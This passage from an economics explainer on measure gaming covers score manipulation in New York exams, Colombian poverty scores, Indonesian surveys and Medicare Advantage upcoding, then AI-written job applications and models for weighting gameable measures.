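| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and central marking removed the rest. Central marking alone might have worked, but no school tried it.

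Pressure on schools to raise their pass rates, the explanation Campbell's law suggests, does not seem to be why teachers did this. Teachers raised 60% of borderline scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by these exams, and 42% between 2008 and 2010, after both had started. Schools that had missed their federal targets manipulated scores no more than schools that had met them. In a randomised experiment that paid schools bonuses partly for exam results, the rate of manipulation was slightly lower in the schools that could earn the bonus.

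Teachers did respond to what was at stake for their pupils. Manipulation faded at the mark of 55 as that mark stopped counting towards graduation, and grew at 65. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. This motive still puts pressure on the indicator, but an education department would not find it by looking at its own incentives for schools.

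Not all pupils had the same chance of this help. At the school in the 10th percentile, teachers raised 24% of borderline scores, compared with 56% at the school in the 90th. Black and Hispanic pupils and those with poor behaviour records were less likely than others to have a borderline score raised. (They still had more scores raised overall, because more of their scores were borderline.)

The reforms also made it possible to estimate how manipulation affected pupils. Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored near the pass mark with those safely above it, before and after 2011. Having a score raised made a pupil 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate within four years. It also made a pupil 9.8 points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma, apparently because pupils who should have failed did not go back and learn the basics. The second estimate is much less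 certain, with a standard error of 5.1 points against 2.1 for the first.

Of every 100 pupils who failed because teachers could no longer raise their scores, roughly 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23 would not have graduated either way. About 17 lost a diploma they would have received if teachers had raised their scores, and about 10 passed later and went on to advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped. Across the city, manipulation produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year.

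### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households and used a government computer program to turn the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other benefits. About two dozen questions covered schooling, work, income, housing and utilities. A cement floor added 3.6967 points and a dirt floor added none, so a family just above the cutoff could qualify by giving one false answer.

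*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Municipal officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores in 1998 at exactly 47, the eligibility threshold, and grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which gave nobody a reason to appear poor, and found smooth distributions. The break therefore did not reflect a change in the economy. In a web appendix, they also worked out how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score. They found no jump at 47, so the arithmetic of the formula cannot explain the break either.

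The timing suggests that the release of the formula led to the manipulation, but voters also began to want low scores at about the time officials learned how to produce them. At first, many people believed that being interviewed was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out unusually many interviews before the mayoral elections of 1997. People gradually learned that they needed a low score.

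Households can lie to an interviewer, and some reportedly hid belongings or borrowed children. But much of the manipulation happened later, in the offices that processed the forms. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where, in a given month, many families had matching scores on all four parts of the formula. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of them below the cutoff, compared with only about half of all people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31, the same supervisor and the same data-entry clerk.

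Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians were buying support. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of competitiveness. It was smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were many community organisations, but those relationships are very weak, at around 0.03 standard deviations.

The 415,000 people make up 2.3% of the urban records, but this search could detect only crude copying. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) cite the 2011 version of Camacho and Conover's paper and put the cost of the manipulation at 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

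The manipulation helped the families who got benefits and the politicians who got their votes, at the expense of taxpayers and of poorer families who needed the same limited funds. The severity of the resulting errors depends on how poor the admitted families were. Families with a true score of 47 had an average income of about $49 per person per month, adjusted for local prices, compared with $682 for families scoring above 75. Subsidising a family whose true score is 50 is therefore a much smaller mistake than subsidising one whose true score is 80, but the records do not contain the true score in cases where officials invented the answers.

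The manipulation also damaged research. Economists often measure a programme's effect by comparing people just below a cutoff with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. That assumption fails if officials have chosen who falls on which side.

### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia also uses household assets to decide who gets benefits, but it keeps the formula secret. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment within the government's 2015 census of 25 million poorer households to test whether the questions alone change behaviour. In some provinces the census asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in others it asked how many rooms the home had. A second pair of questions covered SIM cards and modern toilets.

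About six months later, a separate national survey asked all respondents about all four items. Households in provinces where the census had asked about flat-screen televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one. (Björkegren and colleagues give 16%, from an earlier working paper.) About 11% of Indonesian households had a flat-screen television, so the difference was less than two percentage points. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and a year later the effect on televisions had disappeared.

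Shop sales of televisions did not fall in those provinces, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from changes in reporting. This is good news for the government, because a family that fully understood the system would have faced the equivalent of a 15% tax on its consumption, which could have discouraged purchases. Taxes on visible signs of wealth can change what people do, as when people in eighteenth-century England and Scotland boarded up their windows to avoid the window tax.

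The survey had no connection with benefits, and the government never used the television question to choose recipients, so nobody gained anything by hiding a television from the survey. The 15% is therefore not the share of families who cheated their way into benefits. Some families may also have hidden a television from the census, but the experiment cannot show how many, because the census did not ask about televisions in the comparison provinces. The harm was to official statistics, since Indonesia uses the same survey to calculate its poverty rates. People gave false answers because of a rule they only suspected, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy prevents gaming.

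### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional, or fee-for-service, Medicare, the government mainly pays doctors and hospitals for the treatment they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a *risk score* that rises with the number and seriousness of the member's recorded diagnoses. Without this adjustment, insurers would try to attract only healthy people.

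The target here is the expected cost of a member's care, and the proxy is the list of diagnoses. The government sets how much each diagnosis adds to the payment using data on patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors have less reason to record every condition. The formula is therefore close to a naive rule. An insurer can raise the payments it receives by recording more diagnoses for the same patients, a practice known as *upcoding*. Even if the extra diagnoses are accurate, the insurer is overpaid when its records are more thorough than the formula assumes.

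This formula has no cutoff, so there is no heap to measure. Comparing the risk scores of the two groups would not work either, because people choose which one to join and may differ in health. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton instead looked at the average risk score of whole local markets. If people move from traditional Medicare to private plans and their records don't change, the market average stays the same, even if the movers are unusually healthy, because it includes them both before and after. But if 20% of people move and their scores rise by 10%, the market average rises by about 2%. Geruso and Layton could therefore measure how much private plans inflate scores by comparing changes in the average across markets where the plans grew by different amounts.

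Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans inflated risk scores by 6% to 16% (*Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion*, UT Austin, 2015). Physician-owned plans had the highest scores, which makes sense because an insurer has to get doctors to write the diagnoses.

The newest official estimate is much larger, but it covers more than upcoding. It comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend 14% more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. The difference is $76 billion, or 12% of all payments to the plans.

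Part of this comes from *favourable selection*, where private plans attract people who cost less than their diagnoses predict. Medicare then overpays even if every record is honest and identical to what a doctor in traditional Medicare would have written. MedPAC warns that the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes. The $76 billion is therefore an estimate of the total overpayment, not all of which is gaming.

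The size of the coding effect is also in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an advocacy group that insurers support, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare at just 1.5% to 2%. The group has an interest in a low figure, but the analysis came from government officials, so the dispute is not simply between insurers and their critics.

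Taxpayers fund most of the overpayment, but everyone in Medicare also pays a premium for doctors' services. MedPAC (2026) estimates in a press release that the overpayment will raise these premiums by a total of about $11 billion in 2026. People in traditional Medicare pay their share of this increase and get nothing for it. Insurers gain, and so do many of their members, because plans spend some of the money on extra benefits such as dental care.

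### When manipulation helps somebody

The basic model counts every wrong admission as a harm, w, when calculating welfare cost. This is hard to apply to the New York results. If the target is knowledge of algebra, every raised score led to a wrong decision. But the state also wanted pupils to finish school, and raising a borderline score enabled about one in six of those pupils to do so. For them, w may well be negative, while for the one in ten who missed advanced courses it is positive, so a single value would hide the difference between the pupils the practice helped and those it hurt.

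The gain also depends on what a diploma is worth. Dee and colleagues cite several studies in which finishing high school raised earnings, and one from Texas in which passing a last-chance exam made almost no difference to them. If employers treat a diploma as evidence of knowledge, the extra graduates may have made everyone else's diploma less valuable. A comparison between two groups of pupils in the same city cannot detect that loss, because it would affect both groups.

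Research elsewhere has also found mixed effects. In Sweden, Diamond and Persson found that pupils with inflated test scores later got between half a year and a year more education. When Romania installed cameras in exam halls, cheating fell, but so did the number of poor students who went to college. But Apperson, Bueno and Sass found that American pupils from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school. These findings do not justify cheating, because if a pass mark keeps out people who would benefit from passing, a lower mark would help them openly and would not depend on which teacher marked the paper.

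Most of Medicare's $76 billion overpayment is a transfer from taxpayers to others, so the whole amount should not be counted as a welfare cost. The welfare cost does include the wages of people whom insurers pay to search medical records for extra diagnoses, but none of these studies measured that effort.

Bunching cannot measure the effort spent on gaming either. The width of a dip indicates how far people will move a score to pass, but that distance depends on the effort each point takes relative to the value of passing. If both were halved, the dip would stay the same while the total effort fell by half. In New York the effort was probably tiny, since a teacher needs only a moment to add an essay point. Manipulation even saved pupils effort, because it made those with raised scores 70 percentage points less likely to retake the exam within two years. People who do their own gaming, such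 as job applicants, may put in much more effort.

It is also hard to tell from these data how a different rule would have performed. The heap at 65 does not show how many scores teachers would have raised to 70 if that had been the pass mark, although the shift from 55 to 65 suggests that they would have raised some. New York's reforms made scores harder to change but did not change the pass mark.

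Medicare has changed its payment formula. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* (2026) reports that the estimated overpayment fell from $84 billion in 2025 to $76 billion in 2026, largely because of a new risk adjustment model. Geruso had recommended in 2015 that the formula give less weight to the conditions easiest to manipulate. The $8 billion fall is a rough guide to what a new formula can save, but it does not measure whether the new payments match patients' needs any better.

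## Unequal skill at gaming and the loss of information

Every applicant in the worked example could buy points at the same price, and buying up to 20 was worthwhile. Raising the naive cutoff from 50 to 70 would therefore have corrected the errors. Applicants with ability above 50 would reach 70, everyone else would give up, and the university would admit exactly the people it wants, although some would have to buy points.

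Now suppose that half the applicants at every level of ability cannot game the score, perhaps because they don't know that it's possible. The other half can still add up to 20 points. At a cutoff of 60, applicants who can game need an ability of only 40 to get in, while those who can't need 60. The table gives the resulting errors as shares of all applicants.

| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants admitted | Qualified applicants rejected | Total errors |
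|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 70 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Every cutoff from 50 to 70 misclassifies 10% of applicants, and any cutoff outside that range misclassifies more. Moving the cutoff within that range only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. The university cannot tell whether an applicant who scores 60 has an ability of 60 or 40.

If a share g of applicants can game, a cutoff c in this range wrongly admits g(70 − c)% of all applicants and wrongly rejects (1 − g)(c − 50)%. The best cutoff is 70 if more than half can game and 50 if fewer can. The smallest possible error is 20% times g or 1 − g, whichever is smaller, so it is largest when half of applicants can game and zero when all or none can. If 90% can game, a cutoff of 70 misclassifies only 2% of applicants, but all of them are qualified people who cannot game, and they make up two in five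 of that group.

### Spence's condition and muddled information

Differences in how much effort gaming takes can also help a decision-maker, if gaming is easier for the people the decision-maker wants to select. The economist Michael Spence described this case in 1973. Suppose a job is worth 1 to every applicant, and a carefully tailored application takes time and effort worth 0.8 to an able worker and 1.2 to a less able one. If an employer requires such an application, only able workers will submit one, even if its content is useless to the employer.

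Spence's condition is that each further increase in the signal is easier for people of higher quality. Frankel and Kartik note that when this holds and the decision-maker wants to treat higher-quality people more favorably, there is an equilibrium in which the signal reveals everyone's quality. A designer who can commit to a rule then has no advantage over one who keeps refitting it.

In the university example, the error rate depends on who can game. Every cutoff from 50 to 70 makes no mistakes if the half who can game are exactly the qualified half, and errs on 20% of applicants if they are the unqualified half. The 10% in the table applies when skill at gaming is unrelated to ability.

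Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in both respects. Each person has a *natural action*, which is what the person would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines the cost of doing more. An observer sees only the result and cannot separate the two. In the linear model that Frankel and Kartik use in their work on manipulable data, showing x when the natural action is η costs a person with gaming ability γ

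(x − η)² / (2mγ)

where m is how easy the measure is to manipulate in general. If the rule rewards each unit of x by β, the person raises x until the next unit costs β, which gives

x = η + mβγ

If everyone has the same γ, the second term is a constant that the observer can subtract. If γ varies independently of η, the share of the variance in x that comes from the natural action is

k = σ_η² / (σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ²)

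This is the same k as for a noisy test, except that the size of the error now depends on β, the weight the rule gives the measure. With a standard deviation of 12 in natural actions and 9 in the points people add by gaming, k is 0.64, as before. Doubling β raises the second standard deviation to 18 and lowers k to 0.31. The measure becomes less informative as decisions depend on it more, which is the basic argument for giving it less weight.

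The stakes also rise when more people use the same measure. Frankel and Kartik show that revealing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. If landlords start checking credit scores, for example, borrowers have more reason to inflate them, and banks may learn less from the scores.

A technology that makes gaming easy for everyone has different effects under muddled information and in Spence's model. Under muddled information, a test score contains information that does not come from gaming, so the ranking stays the same if everyone can inflate their score equally. In Spence's model, a tailored application is informative only because it is harder for some people to produce than for others, so a tool that makes it effortless for everyone makes it uninformative.

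### A model of applicants with AI

Generative AI may not make gaming equally easy for everyone, since some people use it much better than others. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) ask how an employer should hire as these differences in skill grow.

The employer in the model hires a fixed share ρ of a large pool of applicants. It sees each applicant's *observable quality* z, a summary of credentials and work history. It does not see *latent quality* x (the other attributes that matter for the job) or *manipulation ability* θ (gaming ability, which has no effect on the work). Hiring an applicant is worth v(z, x) to the employer.

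Each applicant submits a report r about latent quality, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Understating x is free, and overstating it costs

c((r − x)₊ / θ)

where (r − x)₊ is the amount by which the report exceeds the truth, or zero if it doesn't. The function c starts at zero and rises ever more steeply. The employer commits to a rule Q(z, r), the probability of hiring someone with observable quality z and report r. Getting the job is worth 1, so the applicant chooses the report that maximises

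Q(z, r) − c((r − x)₊ / θ)

Qian and Yu judge a rule by its social welfare, the average of v(z, x)A − C, where A is an applicant's chance of getting the job and C is what the applicant spends on the report. The average of A must equal ρ. They assume that, among applicants with the same observable quality, skill at manipulation is unrelated to latent quality.

Qian and Yu prove that as manipulation ability becomes more dispersed, the extra welfare from using reports falls to zero and the best rule approaches hiring on observable quality alone. They call this *strategic feature collapse*. Frankel and Kartik had a similar result for linear rules, but Qian and Yu's result covers every possible rule, including those that offer different chances of a job for different reports.

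The proof compares two applicants with the same observable quality. One has latent quality higher by d, and the other has manipulation ability higher by g. Under any rule, the better applicant's chance of getting the job can exceed the other's by at most c(d/g), because if the difference were larger, the skilled manipulator would gain by submitting the better applicant's report.

Suppose that c(u) = u² and that manipulation ability is evenly spread from 1 to 1,001. Compare two groups of applicants, one with latent quality one unit lower than the other. Someone in the weaker group with 10 more units of manipulation ability than a rival in the better group can bring their chance of getting the job within (1/10)², or 1 percentage point, of the rival's. Ten units is only 1% of the range, so nearly everyone in the better group has such a counterpart in the weaker one. On average, then, the better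 group can be at most about 2 percentage points more likely to get the job, whatever rule the employer uses.

If manipulation ability instead ranged from 1,000 to 1,001, everyone would be extremely good at manipulating, but the collapse would not happen because the employer could require a much higher report, just as the university could move its cutoff to 70.

### The dual-track rule

When applicants differ only to a limited extent in their ability to manipulate reports, the reports still have some value. Qian and Yu propose a *dual-track* rule for using them. The employer hires applicants with high observable quality directly, without asking for a report. Some applicants it would otherwise reject can qualify with a sufficiently impressive report. To make room for them, the employer slightly raises the cutoff for direct hiring.

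The second track works because there is a limit to how well anyone can game. Let H be the highest manipulation ability among applicants with a given observable quality, and let u* be the point at which c(u*) = 1, so that the report costs as much as the job is worth. An applicant will overstate latent quality by at most u*θ. If the employer demands a report of a + u*H, an applicant who has to exaggerate to reach it will do so only if

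x − a ≥ u*(H − θ)

Since manipulation ability θ cannot exceed H, no applicant with latent quality below a will qualify. Applicants with latent quality above a can qualify if their θ is close enough to H.

In one of Qian and Yu's examples, z and x are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, an applicant is worth z + 4x, and the employer hires half the pool. An applicant whose true value is x can report r at a cost of (r − x)²/(2θ²), with θ uniform from 0.5 to 1. Hiring on z alone gives an average value of 2.75 per hire, compared with 3.52 if the employer could also see x.

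Suppose the employer hires everyone with z above 0.67, and anyone else who submits a report of at least 1.81. Every such report is an exaggeration, since x never exceeds 1. Only applicants with x above 0.4 can qualify this way, and those who do have an average x of 0.8. They fill about a third of the jobs and raise the average value per hire to 3.07. But they spend an average of 0.72 each on their reports, which reduces the average net value per hire to 2.83. Producing the reports therefore uses up three quarters of the gain from better hiring.

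The gain over hiring on observable quality alone shrinks as candidates' ability to manipulate becomes more spread out. Qian and Yu show that the best possible rule gains about D/s, where s is the scale of the spread and D depends on the market. They also show that, under some regularity conditions, a well-chosen dual-track rule does equally well up to terms that vanish faster than 1/s. A single report requirement is enough when costs are quadratic. For some other cost functions, it helps to add a lower requirement that gives candidates who meet it only a chance of the job.

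The rule is hard to apply because the employer has to know the upper limit H for each level of observable quality. If manipulation ability has no upper limit, D is zero. The second track also doesn't help strong applicants who are bad at gaming. Qian and Yu cite concurrent work by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap intermediate assessment gives inexperienced applicants a chance again. This seems a more natural remedy where such an assessment exists.

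### Reports that no longer change who gets the job

A private employer cares about the value of its hires but not about what applicants spend. If two rules select the same people, the employer has no reason to prefer the one under which applicants spend less.

Qian and Yu construct a market in which this matters as much as it could. Everyone's ability to manipulate rises much faster than the differences in ability between people. The employer can do no better than to hire on observable quality alone. But it also requires the people it would hire to submit a report so inflated that producing it costs nearly as much as the job is worth. They all comply because the job is still worth slightly more. The employer hires the same people it would have hired anyway, and they lose almost everything they gain from being hired.

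This example proves that such waste is possible, but not that employers will cause it. The employer is indifferent between asking for the reports and not asking, so if reading them took even a little effort, it would have a reason to stop. In practice, an employer may not notice that the cover letters it asks for have stopped being useful, because applicants do most of the work.

### AI-written applications on Freelancer.com

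Some of the most detailed evidence on AI-written applications comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the company gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers cannot see who has used it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it fitted the job, and used click data to measure how long each applicant took to read the post and reply.

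Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the market looked much as Spence's model predicts. Applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application, but the same person wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it. Freelancers who had taken longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $26, in a market where prices ranged from $30 to $250.

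In the period from late March 2024, that figure was $15. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the company's tool averaged 11.9. Among those proposals, the ones that took longer were less tailored. Tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating, although the time an applicant had spent still did, almost as strongly as before. Employers cannot see that time, and they can no longer infer it from the text.

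Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing this signal affects hiring by fitting a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulating the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth by ability got 19% fewer jobs and those in the bottom fifth got 14% more. One reason is that more able freelancers tended to have higher costs of doing the work, which put them at a disadvantage when competing on price alone. Reputation and other visible characteristics could not replace the proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Wages fell by 5%, which more than offset the weaker hires and left employers very slightly better off.

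The simulation removes the signal entirely, but employers in 2024 still gave tailoring more than half its earlier value. The 19% and 14% are therefore better read as estimates of what would happen to the market if proposals became useless than as measurements of what had happened by 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform, from January to September 2023, for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the letter and the job post, and compared how letters changed after the AI tool's launch for members with and without access to it. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actual use increased it by 1.31. They also estimated that access raised the chance of an employer getting in touch by about 5%, but this result did not hold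 in their robustness checks.

After the launch, the relationship between tailoring and hearing from an employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters, so people who wrote their own also lost some of the benefit of tailoring. Employers who had hired on the platform before adjusted more than those who had not. The relationship between a freelancer's reputation score and hearing from an employer became 22% stronger. Qian and Yu's model predicts this shift towards observable quality, which disadvantages newcomers who have no reputation yet.

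These market-wide changes come from comparing the market before and after the tool's launch, without a control group. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the changes may reflect AI writing in general more than this particular tool. Cui and colleagues also found no change in the overall number of hires, in completed jobs or in wages. This does not rule out the losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because Cui and colleagues' data end five months after the launch and aggregate figures would not show whether abler people were losing jobs to less able ones.

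### When writing help improves hiring

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a large experiment on another online labour market that suggests the opposite. In June and July 2021, the experiment randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers software that corrected the spelling and grammar in their résumés and suggested clearer wording, but did not write the text.

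Jobseekers with the software were 8% more likely to find work (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). If good writing had been a signal of ability, the software would have led employers to hire worse workers and rate them lower. But employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers with the software and 8.835 for those without it. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing helps employers understand what an applicant can do, which they call the "clarity view", as opposed to the "signaling view".

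This result is compatible with the findings from Freelancer.com. Correcting a jobseeker's grammar makes true information easier to read, whereas a tool that writes the whole proposal can make applicants seem to have studied the job when they haven't. The experiment also gave the software only to some new arrivals for about five weeks, so employers had little reason to change how they read résumés. The experiment is good evidence that writing help can improve a match, but it didn't test what happens once every applicant has such help and employers know it.

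*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. In its model, access to generative AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals relative to non-experts'. The paper also reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing. According to a Columbia Business School summary of an earlier version, generative AI made evaluators 4% to 9% less able to distinguish skilled candidates from less qualified ones. This loss is much smaller than the complete collapse in Qian and Yu's limiting case.

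### Whether good gamers are good candidates

Qian and Yu assume that manipulation ability is independent of latent quality, which rules out both possibilities in Cowgill and colleagues' model. They defend this by arguing that, among surgeons with similar qualifications and experience, skill at using AI to polish a résumé need not indicate skill in the operating theatre. The assumption is plausible for surgery, but less so for jobs in which using AI or writing well is part of the work.

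Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most. Cui and colleagues report that on Freelancer.com, people whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained only about half as much from access to the tool. If those who tailored their letters least were also the weaker candidates, the tool was most useful to the people employers wanted to screen out. In the university example, this would move the error from 10% towards 20%, so assuming independence would understate the damage.

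School exams in Brazil provide evidence for the opposite case. *Stakes and Signals*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares similar students who took the same standardised test either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake for them, or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between richer and poorer students was wider when admission was at stake, as one would expect if richer students had paid for test preparation. Yet the admission exam scores predicted students' results at university better than the accountability exam scores did, whereas the muddled-information model with independent gaming ability implies that they should have been less informative.

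Higher stakes made the score a better predictor while putting poorer students further behind. One explanation is that the students who prepared for the test were also the ones who would do well at university, because they were more motivated or because their families could go on helping them. Some of the preparation may also have improved their ability. Another explanation is that many students did not try hard when the test did not affect them, so the low-stakes scores were a poor measure of ability.

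## Giving a gameable measure less weight

When skill at gaming is unrelated to the target, relying less on a measure makes it more informative, but the decision-maker then makes less use of that information. Frankel and Kartik find that the weight that best balances the two effects is lower than the weight that best fits the data.

### The best weight in a simple case

Frankel and Kartik's model concerns how much to give someone, not whether to accept them. Suppose a lender wants to set each borrower's credit limit y equal to the natural action η, which here is the amount the borrower can safely repay. The lender sees only the borrower's financial data x and uses a linear rule:

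y = β₀ + βx

Borrowers with gaming ability γ respond as in the linear model described earlier:

x = η + mβγ

The lender's loss is the average squared difference between y and η. Suppose that η and γ each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and that m, the general ease of gaming, is also 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y − η = β₀ − (1 − β)η + β²γ

The lender can choose β₀ so that the average difference is zero, which cancels out the average amount of gaming. The loss is then the variance of the remaining terms:

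L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from underrating real differences between borrowers, and the second is the loss from gaming. Gaming ability affects the limit through β² because a higher weight makes people inflate their data more and makes each inflated unit count for more.

A naive lender sets β to 1, because x equals η in ungamed data. The loss is then 1. A lender that ignored the data and gave everyone the same limit would also have a loss of 1, so the naive lender gains nothing from the data.

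When people respond to a weight of β, the best straight-line prediction of η from x has a slope of 1/(1 + β²). At the fixed point, this slope equals the weight in use, so β = 1/(1 + β²), which gives a weight of 0.68 and a loss of 0.32. The commitment rule minimises L(β) directly. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2β³ + β = 1, so the best weight is 0.59 and the loss is 0.29.

Frankel and Kartik's split of the loss explains why the best weight is below the fixed point:

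E[(y − η)²] = E[(E[η|x] − η)²] + E[(y − E[η|x])²]

The first part, the information loss, remains even with the best use of x, and the second, the misallocation loss, comes from departing from it. With the straight-line prediction standing in for E[η|x], the simple case gives these values:

| Weight β | Best-fitting weight on the resulting data | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
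|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (data ignored) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (commitment) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the fixed point the misallocation loss is zero, its minimum, so a small change in the weight barely raises it. The information loss, however, falls steadily as the weight falls. Cutting the weight by 0.01 reduces the information loss by 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 of misallocation loss, which economists call a first-order gain against a second-order loss. A cut ten times as large reduces the information loss by about ten times as much, 0.064, but adds more than ninety times as much misallocation loss, 0.036. The best weight is therefore only moderately below the fixed point.

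That argument shows only that a small cut in the weight helps. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear rule also puts less weight on the measure than the fixed point does. This is harder to prove because the loss can have more than one local minimum and there can be several fixed points.

An analyst who studied borrowers' behavior under the commitment rule would recommend raising the weight to 0.74, and would be right that this would make limits more accurate if borrowers didn't react to the change. Statisticians also shrink weights to avoid fitting noise in small samples. Enough data removes that reason for shrinking them, but not Frankel and Kartik's, which is that borrowers react to the weight.

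### The size of the gain and who pays for it

Moving from the naive rule to the fixed point reduces the loss by 68%, and moving from the fixed point to the commitment rule reduces it by 9%. In this case, a lender that refits its rule until the weight settles gets most of the available benefit.

The gain is larger if people who are good at gaming tend to be poor risks. With a correlation of −0.5 between η and γ, committing to the best weight cuts the loss by 19%, from 0.53 to 0.43. With a correlation of +0.5, gaming is itself a sign of a good risk, and the loss falls only from 0.151 to 0.145.

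The lender's loss doesn't include what borrowers spend on gaming, which is mβ²γ/2 per borrower. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces this spending by a quarter. A public authority that included the spending in the welfare cost would therefore choose a weight below 0.59.

The lower weight also changes who gets credit. An extra standard deviation of gaming ability adds 0.47 units of credit at the fixed point but 0.35 under commitment, a fall of 25%. The amount added by an extra standard deviation of true ability to repay falls by 14%, from 0.68 to 0.59. A borrower whose ability to repay is one standard deviation above average gets a smaller limit under the commitment rule, unless their gaming ability is at least 0.8 standard deviations below average. The borrowers who gain most have both low ability to repay and low gaming ability.

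### Competition between lenders

A dominant search engine or a government benefits agency can keep a measure's weight low more easily than a bank with competitors can. If every bank used a weight of 0.59 and borrowers inflated their data accordingly, one small bank could predict repayment better than its rivals by switching to 0.74, with little effect on how borrowers behave across the market. The other banks would have the same reason to switch, and borrowers would game more as the banks raised their weights. The weights would settle at 0.68, where no bank could do better by changing only its own weight.

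Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and they say the same of colleges that use SAT scores. A government that regulated how much weight lenders give a score could aim for the commitment rule. Frankel and Kartik note that colluding lenders might also move toward it. A regulator would have a hard time telling collusion from a legitimate effort, since banks that agreed to ignore useful data could defend the agreement as a way to improve accuracy.

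### Pass-or-fail decisions

The result applies to linear rules, which can give an output such as 0.59, but a university must either admit or reject an applicant. It can still make the chance of admission rise gradually with the score. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that randomness can make pass-or-fail decisions more accurate and reduce the costs of gaming.

In the university example where only half of the applicants can buy points, the best cutoff misclassifies 10% of applicants. Suppose the university instead admits nobody with a score below 40 and everybody with a score above 60, and the chance of admission rises steadily in between. Each point in that range adds 1/20 to the chance, which is exactly what the point costs, so nobody gains by buying one.

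Applicants now spend nothing on gaming, and their scores equal their ability. The only mistakes come from the lottery, which wrongly admits 2.5% of all applicants and wrongly rejects another 2.5%, so total errors are half those of the best cutoff.

The lottery is worse for qualified applicants near the old cutoff. Someone with an ability of 51 would certainly get in under a cutoff of 50, but has only a 55% chance under the lottery. A university would also find it hard to defend rejecting that person while admitting someone with an ability of 45. If everyone could game equally well, a cutoff of 70 would make no mistakes, so it would be more accurate than the lottery.

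### Combining several measures

Most scores combine several measures, some easier to game than others. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends the model to this case. According to Frankel and Kartik's summary, Ball finds that under certain conditions the commitment rule gives every measure less weight than the fixed-point rule does.

Ball mainly studies a score that an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, calculates for a lender. Both want accurate decisions, but the bureau cannot control what the lender does with the score. If the bureau cut every weight by 10%, the lender would scale the score back up. The bureau therefore cannot make decisions more accurate when the score uses only one measure. With several measures, it can change their relative weights, and a lender that sees only the total cannot undo the change.

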